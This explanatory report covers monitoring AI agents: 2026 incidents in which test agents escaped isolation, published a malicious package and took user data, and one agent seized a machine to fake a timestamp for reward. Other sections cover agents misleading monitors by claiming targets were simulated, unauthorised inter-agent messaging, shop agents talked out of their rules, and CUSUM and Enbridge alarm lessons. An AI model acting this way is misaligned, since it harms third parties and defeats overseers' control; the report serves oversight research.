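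Anthropic's first scan found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was almost 2,000 times higher, but most of that gap comes from differences in what each organisation counted. All of AISI's runs had open internet access, whereas Anthropic scanned every run in which it thought access was possible. AISI's count also included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted break-ins. Neither figure measures how often agents do this in ordinary use, where the public versions' safeguards are on and agents are rarely asked to attack anything.

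Anthropic's figure is more useful for judging its old practice of reviewing a sample. Suppose that reviewers pick a fraction *f* of transcripts at random and recognise every bad one they read. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the six affected runs is

1 − (1 − *f*)⁶.

A 1% sample would have a 5.9% chance of catching at least one of the problem runs, and a 10% sample would have a 47% chance. To reach 95%, reviewers would need to read 39% of all transcripts, or about 55,000. Anthropic has not said how large its samples were. Sampling works well for problems that occur in one run in 50, but when they occur in one in 23,500, a clean sample gives almost no reassurance.

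### Why a search can miss what it is looking for

The July scan failed at the collection stage by leaving out one set of runs with internet access. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. A search can't rule out problems in records it doesn't cover, and the people running it may be wrong about which records it covers.

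Anthropic then ran a much broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. A person spending one minute on each would need about 85 working years, and a minute is far too short to review a run that lasted 34 hours, so an AI reviewer was the only practical choice.

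The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is moderately good news, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this one already knew what those four looked like. The finding also does not rule out milder cases.

An agent's written reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested its offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, on three of the incidents. In the Mythos 5 case, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

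Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor can also make it miss incidents. In another of the incidents, an internal research model realised late in its run that its target was real, and wrote this down. The monitor flagged the case only when it was given what the model had written, and not when it was given the actions and results alone. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whatever either version flags. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would also combine the false alarms of both versions, and Anthropic has not published how many there would be.

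Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, rebuilt AISI's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers and warn that invalid justifications like these could make monitoring harder.

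In its separate checks on training tasks, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### What live monitoring could have changed

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes but one common failure: "they weren't being monitored". His description fits AISI and Anthropic better than OpenAI, where monitors raised alerts and people decided to carry on. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment good science but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

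The amount of warning that live monitoring gives varies widely. The Mythos 5 run at Anthropic had 1,881 actions. The agent reached the real internet at about the 30th and published a malicious software package at about the 1,395th. Anthropic's affected runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, a supervisor alerted at the first connection would have had between 7 and 25 hours to end the run before it published the package. There was far less time to act after that. The registry removed the package in under an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it.

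In the run that Anthropic studied most closely from the attacks on the company with the matching name, the agent found the company's website at about action 1,816 of 2,074 and began downloading user data 25 actions later. By the same calculation, that took between 7 and 25 minutes. A supervisor who took the half hour that OpenAI's new rules allow for assessing an alert would have been too late. In cases like this, the monitor has to block the action itself and alert a person afterwards.

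Anthropic has since built monitors that do this and finds that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. As with OpenAI's hindsight test, it designed them after learning what had happened. Anthropic's ordinary cyberattack filters would also have stopped the three incidents it tested, but they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many before the agent had reached the internet. The instructions for the exercise were enough to trigger them. Anthropic doesn't use these filters in cyber tests because they would stop legitimate ones too.

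AISI's agents were harder to monitor than Anthropic's. Anthropic's agents were supposed to have no internet access, so any connection was a deviation and a simple rule could have triggered an alert. AISI's agents were allowed online to download tools. A monitor would have had to distinguish a permitted visit to a code-sharing site from an attempt to deceive the site's users, and someone would first have had to define that difference in writing.

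Stored records are better than live monitoring for some purposes. They let Anthropic find and notify victims who had noticed nothing, and let its researchers replay runs from chosen points. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but in replays from the same point it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The original stop may therefore have been luck, though anyone watching live might reasonably have found it reassuring.

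### What AISI and Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It deployed a classifier, an automated filter that blocks an action when an agent tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

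Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to running tests without internet access by default, verifying this isolation before every evaluation, checking that the task is solvable, and monitoring each run live against a stated scope. Their prompts must also give limits as instructions, such as telling the agent not to access the internet, instead of asserting that it has no access. Verifying isolation before each run is probably the most valuable of these measures, since Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

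AISI announced in August that it would add finer controls on network traffic, require a justification for internet access in each evaluation, and introduce live monitoring that could flag or block out-of-scope actions. It also committed to auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. By October, it no longer allowed open internet access by default in cyber tests, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) refers to extensive work on security, sandboxing and monitoring since the incident. OpenAI wants outside testers to notify it of incidents more clearly. It says AISI told it about the July tests on August 3, six days after shutting them down.

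The new monitors may become less useful as models change. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening in the models AISI tests before release.

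## Slow drift in long-running AI agents

When an agent drifts, no single action stands out. In the AISI and Anthropic cyber tests, by contrast, a monitor could have flagged individual actions, such as connecting to the internet. Some of the best-documented examples of drift come from agents that ran small office shops, where customers argued them out of their instructions.

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was instructed to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people restocked the fridge. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and others then got it to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten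 cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount although 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius agreed with the objection and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

A newsroom got its own Claudius that November, and The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) gives a clearer sequence of events over three weeks. While only a few people were in the chat, the agent refused to stock cigarettes and wrote that it would not order PlayStation 5s "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced that everything would be free for two hours the following Monday. When another accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing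 someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging, it set every price to zero. Around the same time it ordered a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

Anthropic replaced this version with one that ran on a newer model and had an AI manager, Seymour Cash. The two agents restored prices and kept them in place for a while. Then the first journalist produced forged board minutes suspending the manager's authority. Claudius told the manager that this looked like fraud, and the manager demanded confirmation from a named person. After the two agents discussed it, the manager accepted the forged decision anyway, and everything was free again.

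### When a supervisor should have stepped in

In the newsroom, the best time to intervene was probably when the agent announced the free Monday. Giving away all the stock plainly contradicted the instruction to make a profit, and a supervisor could have cancelled the event before anyone took anything. The agent posted the announcement at 1:45 p.m. on an earlier day, and the event was due to start at noon, so there were at least 22 hours to act. Stepping in earlier, during the conversation about the Soviet Union, would have meant treating odd but harmless talk as a deviation. Once prices fell to zero with no end date, the shop would lose more stock the longer a supervisor took to decide.

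The PlayStation order was another clear signal, because the agent had ruled out that exact purchase. The first version's rules required a person to approve each purchase, so purchasing was human-in-the-loop, yet the order still went through. This is weak evidence about approval in general, since Anthropic had set up the trial to find out what would go wrong and the staff were enjoying themselves. Letting the agent continue was reasonable because it could lose at most a small budget and some snacks.

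The right moment to intervene is harder to pick in Anthropic's own shop. Ordinary shops give discounts, and no single discount code would have justified closing this one. When the agent started issuing codes again, that was better evidence of a problem than the codes themselves, because it showed that persuading the agent to change its policy worked for a few days at most. A supervisor who saw this could have taken away its ability to issue codes.

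Some of this happened quickly. One journalist spent hours getting the free Monday, but another got the zero prices with a single false claim, which was deception more than drift. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, filled up with conversation and crowded out its goals. They also said the model had fewer guardrails than the one customers use. Fortune (2026) reports that in a later trial, about 25 journalists tried to make a newer Andon Labs agent misbehave, and it refused requests for edible insects, firearms and marijuana. That is encouraging, but these requests were obviously improper, and an agent could refuse all of them and still give away too many discounts.

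### Agent, surroundings and supervisor

A monitor's readings can change because the agent's behaviour or surroundings have changed. The supervisor's idea of normal can also change, so that the same readings no longer seem worth acting on. All three changes may have happened in the second phase of Anthropic's shop.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that, after the AI manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It turned down over 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. Someone watching only discounts and free items would have missed this and concluded that the agents had become stricter.

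The customers had also changed. Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so discounts may have fallen partly because staff asked for them less often. After several months, staff had also come to find an AI-run shop in the office "surprisingly normal", so Anthropic brought in the journalists, who soon found weaknesses its own staff were no longer looking for.

Drift can be especially hard to detect when an agent's surroundings change but its behavior does not. If a user withdraws a requirement and the agent keeps following it, a monitor that compares the agent with its own past behavior will find nothing unusual. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary test tasks into conversations in which the user revises the request. Across 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated information.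 On another set of tasks, making the system write out which requirements still applied before it answered raised scores from 0.367 to 0.467.

When a supervisor's idea of normal drifts, the agent's logs don't show it. For example, AISI was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that in some of 695 incidents involving AI agents, supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected.

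### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have measured the first kind of drift by giving agents a goal and then pressuring them to abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The goal was to maximise profit in some runs and to minimise the emissions of the companies in the portfolio in others, and the agent could not do both. In each simulated quarter, the agent bought and sold shares. It also received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no explicit instruction to switch.

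The drift score measures how much the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal falls under pressure. An agent that invests 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. The drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

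In a harder version of the test, agents were told to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to their own. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of the temporary goal. Its only drift was small and came from failing to sell shares it had bought during the temporary phase. All the models drifted more by keeping old investments than by making bad new ones. A monitor that checks only an agent's actions would miss this kind of drift, because detecting it requires knowing what the agent should have done.

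Arike and colleagues then tested why agents drift. Replacing the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length caused little drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main reason. Replacing only the agent's own past replies with random strings caused much more drift. They concluded that agents tend to continue patterns in their own record, but called this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

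Newer models did much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini had a drift score of zero apart from minor fluctuations. But when the newer models took over a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had already mismanaged for 30 steps, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across versions of this test. The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank patients by insurance status, most models recovered fully after a takeover.

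A supervisor who notices drift may not fix it by swapping in a better model if the new agent starts by reading the old one's record. Restarting with a clean record and a fresh statement of the goal is safer, but the agent then loses any useful work the old record contained.

Coding agents can drift faster. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a standing rule and 12 programming tasks in a row, and the code contained comments with arguments against the rule. In one setting, the rule was to skip a security check to save time. GPT-5 mini followed the rule in all ten runs at the start but broke it in all ten by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one of ten runs. Someone who checked GPT-5 mini only on the first task would have misjudged its behavior for most of the session.

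The agents mostly drifted towards more security and privacy, which many people would prefer to the rule the agents had been given. But a supervisor relying on that rule would be wrong about what the agent was doing, and an attacker who can edit the comments could exploit the same tendency. The smooth average may also hide sudden changes. Each task counts as either a violation or not, so a gradual rise in the average from 0% to 100% could come from ten agents that each switched abruptly at a different point.

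Agents can also lose rules abruptly. When an agent's record grows too long, the software around it often replaces older parts with a summary, and *Governance Decay* (2026) shows that the summary can leave out the operator's rules. Rules specific to one workplace are more likely to disappear than widely shared norms, which tend to survive. The proposed fix is to keep the rules outside the summarised text. This works only for explicitly stated rules, and a message that convincingly impersonates the operator can defeat it.

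*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that models' divergence from the intended behaviour in long conversations levelled off instead of growing without limit, and that reminders could shift the level at which it settled. Whether this is reassuring depends on the level, since a shop may survive if its discounts settle at 5% but will probably close if they settle at 40%.

Many long runs also fail simply because an early mistake goes uncorrected. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs from six systems. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but the agents usually ignored it. An agent or a tool raised a warning in 31% of runs, but no response to a warning removed the error. In one run,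 an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague a question renamed its own account after him, sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Checking whether the colleague had received the question would have been enough to catch this mistake, whereas a monitor tuned to gradual change would be the wrong tool.

A supervisor checking for drift should look at an agent's actions as well as its stated intentions. In the 2025 investment experiment, asking agents about their goal was a fairly good way to detect drift, because agents that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal at the end. In the 2026 version, however, several models identified the right goal and still failed to act on it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a starker case, in which an agent refused in writing to delete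 a patient's record and then tried to delete it. That test had only four tasks and used older models, so it does not show how common this is.

### A flat total can hide worse behaviour

The models in the experiments above stayed the same while their records changed, but drift can also happen during training, when the model itself changes. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

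OpenAI describes how the habit may have developed. Agents first left notes in shared systems for their own use or to test something. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not the only agents there, and began to reply. Training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI believes the habit began as a side effect of teaching models to work together through an official tool, where communication is useful.

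OpenAI's text gives no figures for the two rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 training runs a day produce an average of 100 cases of unauthorised communication, 99 of them minor and one serious. Counts like these vary from day to day by about the square root of their average, so the standard deviation of the total is about 10. If serious cases rise to ten a day while minor ones stay at 99, the total rises to 109. That is less than one standard deviation above normal and would not trigger an alert at any sensible threshold. If minor cases also fell to 90, the total would stay at 100.

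If a monitor counted only serious cases, its count would average one, with a standard deviation of one. A count of ten would be nine standard deviations above average, and a supervisor would notice the problem on the first day.

Somebody has to decide in advance what counts as serious, which is difficult. OpenAI sorted its cases afterwards, when it knew what the agents had gone on to do. It is easy to choose the wrong category. In the second phase of the Claudius shop, a count of discounts would have improved while refunds and credits grew. Counting more categories helps, but each additional count can cause more false alarms.

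A total can sometimes reveal drift. OpenAI also found that the overall rate at which agents probed the systems around them rose during the same kind of training. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp but had no means of setting the time. It gained full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward for completing the task. If OpenAI had been watching a simple count of such probing, it could have seen the trend.

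### How CUSUM detects small shifts

Once a supervisor has chosen what to count, the next problem is noticing small shifts in the count. The standard alarm in quality control is the three-sigma limit, which alerts when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal. It catches sudden jumps well, but it checks each reading separately, so a long series of slightly high readings may never trigger it.

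The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the small deviations together. It works as follows:

1. Fix a reference average and standard deviation from a period of normal behaviour, and express each new reading *z* as the number of standard deviations above that average.
2. Subtract an allowance *k* from each reading, so that ordinary variation does not accumulate. A common choice is half the shift one wants to detect, so *k* = 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.
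3. Add the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Alert when the sum exceeds a limit *h*, often 5.

In symbols, the sum after reading *t* is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k).

A second sum can detect downward shifts in the same way. Suppose the readings are the share of revenue that a shop gives away in discounts each day, and customers are slowly persuading it to give away more.

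| Day | Reading (standard deviations above normal) | Reading minus 0.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.1 |

CUSUM raises an alert on day 8. The three-sigma limit does not, because the highest reading is only 2.1.

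Quality-control textbooks list how many readings each method needs, on average, before it alerts. The figures below are for CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, set to detect shifts in both directions.

| Size of the shift (standard deviations) | Three-sigma limit: average readings to an alert | CUSUM: average readings to an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alert is a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
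| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With one reading a day, the three-sigma limit takes about five months to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while CUSUM takes between five and six weeks and gives fewer false alarms. The three-sigma limit detects large jumps slightly faster, so it would have been the better alarm on the day the newsroom's prices dropped to zero. It therefore makes sense to run both.

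These figures assume that readings are independent and follow a bell curve. An agent's readings often won't, because one determined customer can influence a whole week of them, and false alarms would then be more frequent than the table shows. The number of false alarms also grows with the number of agents. A company that runs 1,000 agents and takes one reading from each per day should expect about two false alarms a day from CUSUM.

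### A baseline that follows the drift

Both methods need a baseline, and many monitors compute it from recent data so that nobody has to maintain it. Suppose a monitor moves its baseline one-thirtieth of the way towards the latest reading every day, a common form of 30-day average that gives recent days more weight. The agent drifts upward by 0.05 standard deviations a day, and the monitor alerts when the gap between the reading and the baseline reaches 3 standard deviations.

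Each day the drift widens the gap by 0.05, and the update then closes one-thirtieth of it. The gap stops growing when the two cancel out:

gap / 30 = 0.05, so gap = 1.5.

| Day | How far the agent has drifted | Gap the monitor measures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 1.30 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 1.43 |
| 365 | 18.3 | 1.50 |

After a year the agent has moved 18 standard deviations from its original behaviour, but the gap the monitor measures is still only half its threshold of 3. With this baseline, the agent would have to drift by more than 0.1 standard deviations a day for the gap to reach the threshold. A plain average of the previous 30 days stays even closer to the agent's current behaviour, so the gap settles at about 0.78.

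Real readings also vary at random, so the gap of 1.5 is only an average. If individual readings scatter by one standard deviation, about one in 15 will still cross the threshold, and the supervisor will get an alert roughly every two weeks. But the next day's reading would usually be back under the threshold, and the previous month's data would look much the same, so the supervisor could easily dismiss each alert as a false alarm. If the drift is only 0.02 standard deviations a day, the gap settles at 0.6 and alerts come about four months apart.

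CUSUM helps only when the agent drifts fast enough. With a steady gap of 1.5 and an allowance of 0.5, the sum grows by about one a day and soon exceeds 5. But if the agent drifts by less than about 0.017 standard deviations a day, the gap stays below the allowance and the sum does not tend to grow steadily. An agent could move six standard deviations in a year at that rate, and whether the monitor alerted would depend mostly on chance.

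### The cost of a fixed reference

The obvious remedy is to compare the agent with a fixed baseline from a period when someone had checked and approved its behaviour. In the same example, ignoring random variation, a three-sigma limit with a fixed baseline alerts on day 61 and CUSUM on day 24. With random variation, both alert earlier, and a typical three-sigma alert would come after about a month.

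But comparing readings with a fixed reference does not separate drift from legitimate change. During the second phase of its shop, Anthropic switched to newer models, gave Claudius new tools and opened branches in New York and London. Any of these changes could shift the readings without the agent having drifted. If a single legitimate change raises the average by one standard deviation, a CUSUM that is reset after each alert will alert about every ten readings. With daily readings, that makes about 35 false alarms a year. A three-sigma limit would produce about eight.

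The reference therefore needs updating from time to time. An automatic update accepts every change, including the bad ones. If a person has to approve each update and write down the reason, drift can no longer move the reference unnoticed. But that person's idea of normal can drift too. Four shifts of one standard deviation may each look reasonable, yet together they can move the reference by four. Keeping the original reference and checking the total distance from it before each approval would make this visible with little extra work.

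A supervisor could also give a working agent the same set of test tasks every week, so that any change in its answers would reflect a change in the agent rather than in its customers. The 2025 investment experiment made a similar comparison, between each agent's behaviour under pressure and its own behaviour in runs without pressure. The agent would need its accumulated record during the tests, because a fresh copy of the model would not show drift that came from the record. It would be best to test a copy of the working agent, so that the tests do not add to the record of the one in use.

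Some limits need no baseline. A rule against selling anything below cost without a person's approval would have flagged the cheap metal cubes in the first shop and the free Monday in the newsroom, however gradually the agent had reached either decision. Anthropic did something similar in the second phase, when it made each item's purchase price always visible to Claudius and required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts these procedures among its most effective changes, ahead of the AI manager. The rule would also delay the occasional sensible clearance sale, but a person could approve one in a minute.

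## Ambiguous alarms in the Enbridge pipeline spill of 2010

A fixed limit helps only if people act on it. Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, required operators to shut a pipeline down if they could not explain an abnormal reading within ten minutes. On July 25, 2010, one of its oil pipelines burst near Marshall, Michigan. Leak alarms reached the control room in Edmonton, Alberta, within minutes, but staff took more than 17 hours to realise what had happened and restarted the pumps twice in that time.

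About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped into a wetland, a creek and the Kalamazoo River. Around 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil, and by mid-2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, interviewed the staff and had transcripts of their conversations. Its report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), therefore covers both the alarms they received and how they explained those alarms to each other.

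The operators practised supervisory control in its traditional form, starting and stopping each line and watching the readings while it ran.

### Seventeen hours in the control room

The pipe burst at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of stopping the line for a planned ten-hour shutdown. The pumping station at Marshall shut down automatically, and three alarms appeared almost at once. The operator was already stopping that station, so he took the alarms for side effects of the shutdown.

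By 6:03 p.m. the leak-detection software had raised its most serious alarm. The software estimates how much oil should be flowing through each stretch of pipe and compares the estimate with meter readings. By 6:05 the specialist analyst on duty to interpret its alarms had attributed this one to column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms where oil does not completely fill a pipe. The alarm soon cleared, which reassured the operator, although these alarms always clear after a shutdown because the oil stops flowing.

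The next shift arrived at about 8 p.m., and nobody told its lead or its operator about the leak alarm. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information at a shift change but did not require them to write it down.

The new operator restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. Eight minutes later a leak alarm went off, which the night analyst also blamed on column separation. Twenty minutes after the restart, the pressure beyond Marshall was still below 1 pound per square inch (psi), compared with 486 psi just before the rupture. The shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping to fill the gap, and he started a larger pump. When a colleague at the receiving terminal remarked on the slow start, the operator answered that the line must have drained during the shutdown, "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." He shut the line down at 5:03 a.m. Oil had been entering the pipe at about 396,000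 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons in almost an hour.

At 6:35 a.m. a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, who thought they could either call it a leak or call it column separation and try again. The analyst said the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation, and the supervisor told them to try again. The terminal operator could not believe it and later told investigators that the analyst had dismissed his worry about a leak. The second attempt ran from 7:20 to 7:52 a.m., and the pressure never rose above 4 psi.

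On the morning shift, a third operator reviewed the data and found the sharp fall in pressure from the evening before. At 10:16 a.m. a shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager didn't think so, because nobody had phoned and he was sure people would smell a rupture. He was willing to let the control room start the line a third time. At 11:17 a gas company employee phoned to report oil running into a creek, and staff closed the valves on either side of the rupture within about a minute.

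The first emergency call about a smell came at 9:25 p.m., three and a half hours after the rupture. Firefighters searched for natural gas, found none and left. Seven more callers reported the smell over the next 14 hours, and dispatchers told them that the fire department had already investigated. None of these reports reached Enbridge.

The detection delay was five minutes at most and the stopping delay about one. The decision took 17 hours and 14 minutes.

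### What the restarts added to the spill

The NTSB estimates that the two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, or 81% of the total spill. Together, the restarts lasted 91 minutes, less than a tenth of the time between the rupture and its discovery. If staff had left the line off, the spill might have been about a fifth of its actual size.

This decision was easier than most decisions to intervene because the line was already off when the first alarms arrived, and off again when the supervisor had to choose at 6:35 a.m. To be cautious, the supervisor only had to leave it off for longer. The same was true of OpenAI's restart of its evaluations in July 2026, which were also already stopped.

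### How staff set the ten-minute rule aside

Enbridge adopted the ten-minute rule after an almost identical accident. In March 1991 another of its pipelines burst in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff in the Edmonton control room blamed column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then told its regulator that operators would shut down a line after any abnormality "for which a reason cannot be established within a 10-minute period".

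The ten-minute limit stopped applying once someone gave a reason, which took the analyst about two minutes on the evening of the rupture. The rule was flawed because it did not require anyone to check that the reason was correct. It could force a shutdown when staff had no explanation, but not when they were confident in a wrong one, as they had been in 1991.

Enbridge had a stricter rule for column separation. If an operator could not close the gap within ten minutes, the operator had to shut the line down, and the shift lead had to have someone check for a leak on site. Staff broke this rule during both restarts. During the first, a colleague pointed the shift lead to a draft procedure that Enbridge had circulated for comment in May. Under the draft, staff would estimate before a start how long a known gap would take to fill, and the ten minutes would begin only once that time had passed.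 The shift lead made his estimate, about 20 minutes, with the pumps already running. The draft would have allowed half an hour from the start of pumping, but the line ran for 59 minutes.

If staff had stopped both restarts after ten minutes, they would have pumped about 150,000 gallons instead of 683,000, assuming a steady flow rate. They would probably have pumped less, because the inspection after the first attempt might well have found the oil.

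Other written limits failed too. Enbridge required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff when three or more signs on its list of leak triggers appeared, and the control room had three within five minutes of the rupture. Under a separate procedure, operators had to treat a gap of more than 10% between the oil pumped and the oil received as a confirmed leak. In the first restart the gap was about 82%. But that test was not on the list of leak triggers, and the staff discussing the missing oil accepted the explanation that it was filling the pipe.

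One operator told investigators that staff had grown used to exceeding ten minutes. The NTSB compares this to the space shuttle programme before the Challenger accident, where early decisions to fly in breach of requirements made later breaches seem normal. The operators' idea of normal had drifted, and Enbridge's managers seem not to have noticed. Its emergency plan for the pipeline assumed that the control room would recognise a leak and close the valves in eight minutes.

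Column separation was also a poor explanation here. It usually occurs where a pipe changes height, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. On this pipeline, staff had blamed it for only three leak alarms in the previous year, none near Marshall. It was common across all the control room's lines, though, and the night analyst said it accounted for about three in five of the calls he received. The staff judged the alarm by how common column separation was across all those lines, rather than on that stretch of pipe.

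A leak can cause column separation, because oil pouring out of a hole leaves a void that the software reports as such. The analysts may have been right that there was a gap in the oil, but that gap was not evidence against a leak.

The case therefore suggests that a written threshold fails when an innocent explanation for an alarm is enough to satisfy it and nobody has to check that explanation. Poor training also contributed. Few of the staff had ever seen a rupture, the simulators did not include the leak-detection alarms, and operators, analysts and supervisors never trained together. Fear of being punished for stopping a line probably contributed little, because operators had the authority to do so without repercussions.

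### How people respond to alarms that are usually false

False alarms change how people respond to later alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their subjects responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected alarms to be true. If one alarm in five was real, they responded to about one in five. The rest responded to all alarms or to none.

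Psychologists call the majority's behaviour probability matching. Someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones and responds to one in five alarms will ignore four out of five real emergencies. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe probability matching as the extreme form of a general human tendency to spread choices across options even when that lowers the total reward. Research suggests that it is instinctive but that people can override it.

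People who repeatedly experience false alarms also tend to respond more slowly to warnings. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found this in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, which tested how response times depend on the share of warnings that are true. They note that even very sensitive detectors often produce mostly false warnings.

Matching can be expensive. Suppose 5% of alarms are real, a needless stop costs F, and missing a real fault costs 200F.

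| Response to alarms | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|
| Stop every time | 0.95F |
| Stop for 5% of alarms (matching) | 9.55F |
| Never stop | 10F |

Matching is almost as bad as ignoring every alarm and ten times as expensive as stopping for all of them.

Enbridge's staff asked the analyst about each alarm and accepted the same answer every time. That made them closer to the minority in the experiment who never responded than to the majority, although they would have looked diligent to anyone watching.

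### When a doubtful alarm justifies stopping

The table suggests a general rule. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, F the cost of a needless stop, and M the extra cost of missing a real fault instead of stopping for it. Someone who stops will have done so needlessly with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p)F. Someone who carries on will miss a real fault with probability p, so the expected cost of carrying on is pM. Stopping is cheaper when

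(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 50%. If M is four times F, it is 20%. If M is 200 times F, it is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The simpler rule applied earlier to OpenAI's alerts compares p with the cost of a pause divided by the cost of the harm, so it counts the cost of a pause even when the pause was necessary. When M is much larger than F, the two rules give nearly the same answer.

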